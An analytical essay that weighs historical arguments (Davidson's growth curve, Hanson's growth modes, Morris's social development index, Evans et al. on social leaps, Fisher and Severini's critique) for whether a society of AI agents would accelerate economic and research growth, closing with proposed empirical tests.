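No experiment has yet shown that a society of AI agents speeds up as it grows, so people who expect this often argue from human history. They do it in three ways, each with its own premise.

| Forecast | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The historical curve continues | The equation that fitted past growth still holds |
| Another growth mode is due | The next jump in the growth rate will resemble the earlier ones |
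| The same mechanism operates among AI agents | Agents' discoveries lead to more or better agents faster than new ideas get harder to find |

### Extending the curve

According to Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving, world output first grew by more than 0.03 per cent a year in 5000 BCE, by more than 0.3 per cent in 1400 and by more than 3 per cent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took about 6,400 years and the second took 500. If this pattern continued, growth would reach 30 per cent a year within a few decades.

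The pattern has arguably failed already. On an exact hyperbola, each tenfold rise takes a tenth as long as the one before, so growth should have reached 30 per cent in the 1950s, but world output has never grown that fast.

The forecast also depends on what one measures and from when:

| Quantity | Start of the trend | What the trend implies |
|---|---|---|
| World output | 10,000 BCE | growth above 30 per cent a year within decades |
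| Output per person in the richest countries | about 1870 | growth of about 2 per cent a year until 2100 |
| World population | 1963 | growth falls to zero in the 2060s |

Davidson gives some weight to both output trends. He relies more on the recent data, which are better, for the near future, and more on the long series for the distant future. He also cites a survey in which every expert thought it 90 per cent likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5 per cent a year until 2100. But the survey gave them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000, so their answers may partly reflect that choice of period.

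World population and output have fallen behind their accelerating historical trends, so a forecaster who extends those trends has to explain why the acceleration should resume. In his essay for Open Philanthropy, Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment, but he says we can't be sure whether this one will.

A powerful new technology is not enough to accelerate economic growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts that an ordinary desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the American economy has kept growing by about 2 per cent a year. AI may be different because it can do research, but the case for that depends on how AI research would speed up growth, and the historical growth curve adds little evidence.

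### Waiting for the next growth mode

Hanson's forecast doesn't require smooth acceleration. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted three modes to two million years of world output:

| Mode | Doubling time | Doublings of output in that mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 so far |

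Farming output doubled about 246 times as fast as hunting output, and industrial output about 144 times as fast as farming output. If the next growth mode brings a similar speedup, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. According to Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, this forecast assumes that the next transition will resemble earlier ones in its sharpness and in how much it shortens the doubling time, and that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings.

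The narrow range is misleading because it comes from only two transitions and a comparison with the growth of animal brains. The hunting mode depends on two rough population estimates from before 10,000 BCE. When Hanson fitted a simple sum of four exponentials to the same data, the next doubling time was between 18 days and four years. An earlier version, which he announced in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), gave one month to four years.

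Dates are a bigger problem. If industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Hanson gets 2072 by instead using the 16 doublings of maximum brain size during animal evolution, but he acknowledges that brain size is not directly comparable with output.

Hanson tested both models using data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-mode model, which he prefers, predicted 22-fold. But industry was already well under way in 1900, so the test shows only that a model can project growth within an existing mode. It doesn't show that a model can predict a new mode.

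The years since 2000 provide a further test. In the three-mode model, industry overtakes farming in 2020, when the growth rate should be the average of the two modes' rates, or about 5.5 per cent a year. At that rate, output would double in 12 or 13 years, and growth would still be speeding up. Output actually took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

Hanson returned to the forecast in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He expected growth to speed up 60- to 250-fold, which would cut the economy's doubling time from about 15 years to between a week and a month. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. His shorter times fit only if one starts from the 6.3-year doubling time, which the economy has never reached.

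In the article, Hanson also argues that only something that replaces or greatly improves human labour could produce such a jump, because wages account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries. He expected this to be emulated human minds, which companies could copy. This is a better argument than the regularity in the doubling times, and doesn't depend on it. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess, but sees no strong reason why growth modes should follow any pattern.

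### What a weak precedent is worth

Davidson defends a modest use of history. He argues that nobody understands long-run growth well enough to rule out another increase in the growth rate, and that 120 years of steady growth is too short to settle the matter. Karnofsky adds that explosive growth would remain plausible even if history turned out to consist of separate growth modes, though the case for it would be somewhat weaker.

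*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives another reason to consult the historical record. Forecasts based on technical details of AI may all share the same errors, and base rates from the history of technology offer a check on them. But the base rates depend heavily on what counts as one trial.

The estimated chance of a new growth mode in the next century depends on whether that chance is assumed to be constant per century or per doubling of output. Hanson's record contains two changes of growth mode in about 20,000 centuries. If the chance is the same in every century, it is about 1 in 10,000 for the next one. If it is the same for every doubling, of which the record contains about 26, it is about 8 per cent each time, or roughly 1 in 3 over a century in which output doubles every 19 years.

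These answers are too far apart for history to provide a usable probability of explosive growth, but history is a good reason not to dismiss the possibility. It is also a reason to take stagnation seriously. Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible too, because slower population growth will probably slow the growth in the number of researchers.

### The same mechanism in a different population

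Whether the loop between agents and ideas accelerates depends on quantities such as λ and β, which researchers can try to measure directly. A forecast based on this mechanism therefore doesn't require an estimate of world population in AD 1. Human history is still a useful example of such a loop, but agents differ from early humans in ways that could make the loop faster or slower.

Agents start with much of humanity's accumulated knowledge. They don't have to invent writing or arithmetic, so we can't use the slow growth of the first millennia of farming to predict their early progress. But people have already found the easy ideas, so agents' knowledge may grow more slowly from this higher starting point.

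Access to existing human knowledge could also make early results look better than they are. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the historian Ian Morris notes that the Japanese, Korean and Chinese economies grew by around 10 per cent a year while they adopted industrial technologies from the West, and that China's growth is slowing as its economy matures. A society of agents might likewise advance quickly while it learns what people already know, then slow down when it needs discoveries of its own.

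Agents also depend on hardware that people own and goals that people set. A farmer who grew more food could feed more children without anyone's approval. If agents save computing power, their owner decides whether to run more agents or cut the electricity bill, so their discoveries may not lead to a larger population. An owner can also buy thousands of computers before the agents have earned anything. The population then grows because of the owner's budget, and progress may speed up even though the agents' discoveries did not contribute to it.

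Exact copying helps at first, because a new skill can spread without the losses that human learners suffer, but it may be a hindrance in the long term. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) simulates populations in which individuals learn skills from one another with help from AI. When AI replaced social learning, average skill was higher at the beginning, but individuals varied less. A population that used AI only to supplement social learning overtook the first after 18 generations, because its best members were better and everyone could learn from them. The simulations assume that AI reduces variety, so they show only what would follow if it did. Morris similarly argues that many parents might choose to have exact copies of themselves as children if they could, but that this would be an evolutionary dead end.

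Finally, people can change an agent's world at any time by replacing the model, adding memory or shutting everything down. Such interventions could speed up growth or stop it, so a smooth curve is less likely than in human history. Researchers can also use this control to get better evidence than historians can, by running the same society a hundred times and changing one condition.

### Earlier leaps as social leaps

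*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) draws a different lesson from history. It argues that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, not from better individual brains. Primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups, and language let people build on knowledge that no individual could have reconstructed. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let people coordinate over periods longer than a human life. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy. The paper also rejects the idea of a single mind that improves itself to godlike intelligence.

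Evans and his co-authors expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents. An agent with a hard problem could make several copies of itself, give each a part, and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could set up a smaller group of its own. They therefore want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves, with defined roles like those of a judge and jury in a courtroom.

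Part of their evidence comes from single models. In an earlier study, two of them and other colleagues found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 simulate debates between perspectives, and that encouraging these debates made the models more accurate. This suggests that argument helps reasoning, but it doesn't show that a large society of separate agents would do better than one model that argues with itself.

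Some direct evidence supports the view that organisation matters. In the mathematical tests by Lattimer and colleagues, a well-organised group of agents solved more than twice as many hard problems as agents working independently with the same model. But better organisation may bring only a one-time gain. Evans and colleagues give no growth rates for past leaps or for the one they expect, so their argument is much more about the form of the next leap than its speed.

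### A historian who rules out a plateau

For his 2010 book, Morris built an index of social development that includes energy use and the size of the largest city. The index rose by about 900 points between the ice age and the present. If it keeps rising as it has in recent centuries, it will reach about 5,000 a century from now, which Morris describes as four times the change since the ice age.

He accepts that the early evidence is poor but thinks it is good enough. The first modern humans probably each used between 4,000 and 6,000 kilocalories a day, compared with about 230,000 for an average American now, and no plausible error could close that gap. This is enough to show that growth sped up at some point, but not whether it followed a long hyperbola or jumped once around industrialisation.

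Morris considers stagnation the least likely of the possible futures. He argues that if technology stopped improving, people would go on burning fossil fuels and keeping nuclear weapons, and society would collapse. Avoiding collapse would take new technologies that transform society anyway. This is a reasonable argument against a permanent standstill, but it leaves out the possibility that people replace fossil fuels and the economy still grows by only 2 per cent a year.

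Morris also includes the failures. At Sungir, near Moscow, hunter-gatherers buried their dead about 32,000 years ago with thousands of beads carved from bones and teeth. In Peru, people who lived mainly by fishing moved 100,000 tonnes of stone for a single pyramid. Such societies flourished for a while, and most left no successor. After states around the eastern Mediterranean collapsed in about 1200 BCE, recovery took centuries.

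When local societies failed, the world as a whole kept developing because other regions were unaffected. Morris worries that humanity is now running one global experiment, with no outside region from which to recover if it fails. Local failures also matter for artificial societies because one group of agents is more like Sungir than like the whole world. Its owner couldn't use even a reliable trend in world history to predict whether the group will last.

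Morris tells the story of a turkey that concludes after 300-odd peaceful days that it is safe, and is then killed on Thanksgiving. He uses it to argue for studying long-run trends and the forces behind them. Studying the forces seems more important, since another hundred peaceful days would only have made the turkey more confident.

### The case against inevitability

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) examines the history of forecasts like these. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams based a law of accelerating progress on the growth of coal production, and he later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. S-curves have a mixed record too. In 2005 Modis fitted one to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent. US internet use is now about 92 per cent.

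Fisher and Severini argue that anyone who expects AI to transform society has to defend three premises:

- Intelligence without biology is possible, and people could recognise it.
- History works in much the same way over very long periods.
- Technology will keep improving exponentially.

Anyone who calls the transformation inevitable has to be certain of all three. Fisher and Severini consider such certainty closer to faith than to science, though they don't reject the weaker claim that a transformation is likely.

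The second and third premises are serious problems for a forecast that extends the curve or predicts another growth mode. A forecast based on the mechanism doesn't need them, because it requires the loop to work among agents now, regardless of what happened in 5000 BCE. The first premise is also less of an obstacle than it was. Agents already produce long, computer-checkable mathematical proofs, and whether this counts as intelligence matters little for a research loop.

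Their most useful point for forecasters is that belief in rapid progress can help cause it. Companies and governments that expect a decisive advantage from being first will spend heavily to get there. The number of agents then rises because investors believe in the feedback loop, and from outside this could look the same as the loop actually working.

### Observations that would tell the views apart

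If a new growth mode is coming, Hanson expects it to show up first in a small part of the economy that already grows at the new rate. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double. But most fast-growing sectors slow down as they become large, and computing has grown quickly for decades without making the rest of the economy grow at the same rate. The test is whether a sector run by AI keeps its pace as its share of the economy increases. In the discussion that follows *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, one participant calculates that an automated sector doubling every year or two would add about 5 percentage points to world growth once it made up a tenth of the economy.

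If AI spending levelled off, it would be easier to tell whether progress had been speeding up because confident investors kept spending more or because agents' discoveries were accelerating further research. If progress slowed as soon as budgets stopped growing, outside money had probably been driving it. If agents' discoveries kept making research cheaper and progress continued to speed up, those discoveries would be causing at least some of the acceleration.

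Researchers could test the social view of Evans and his co-authors across several generations of models by giving a society of agents and a single agent the same model and the same computing power each time. If the society's lead grew as models improved, organisation would be becoming more important. If the lead shrank, individual ability would matter more than Evans and his co-authors suppose.

The most direct test of the mechanism is a long-running society with fixed computing power, in which only the agents may improve their software and methods. Researchers would record how long each doubling of useful results takes. If successive doublings took 40, 32 and 26 days, that would point to acceleration. If they took 40, 50 and 63 days, that would mean ideas were getting harder to find faster than the agents were improving. The agents should work on problems that people haven't solved, so that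 they can't simply work through inherited knowledge.
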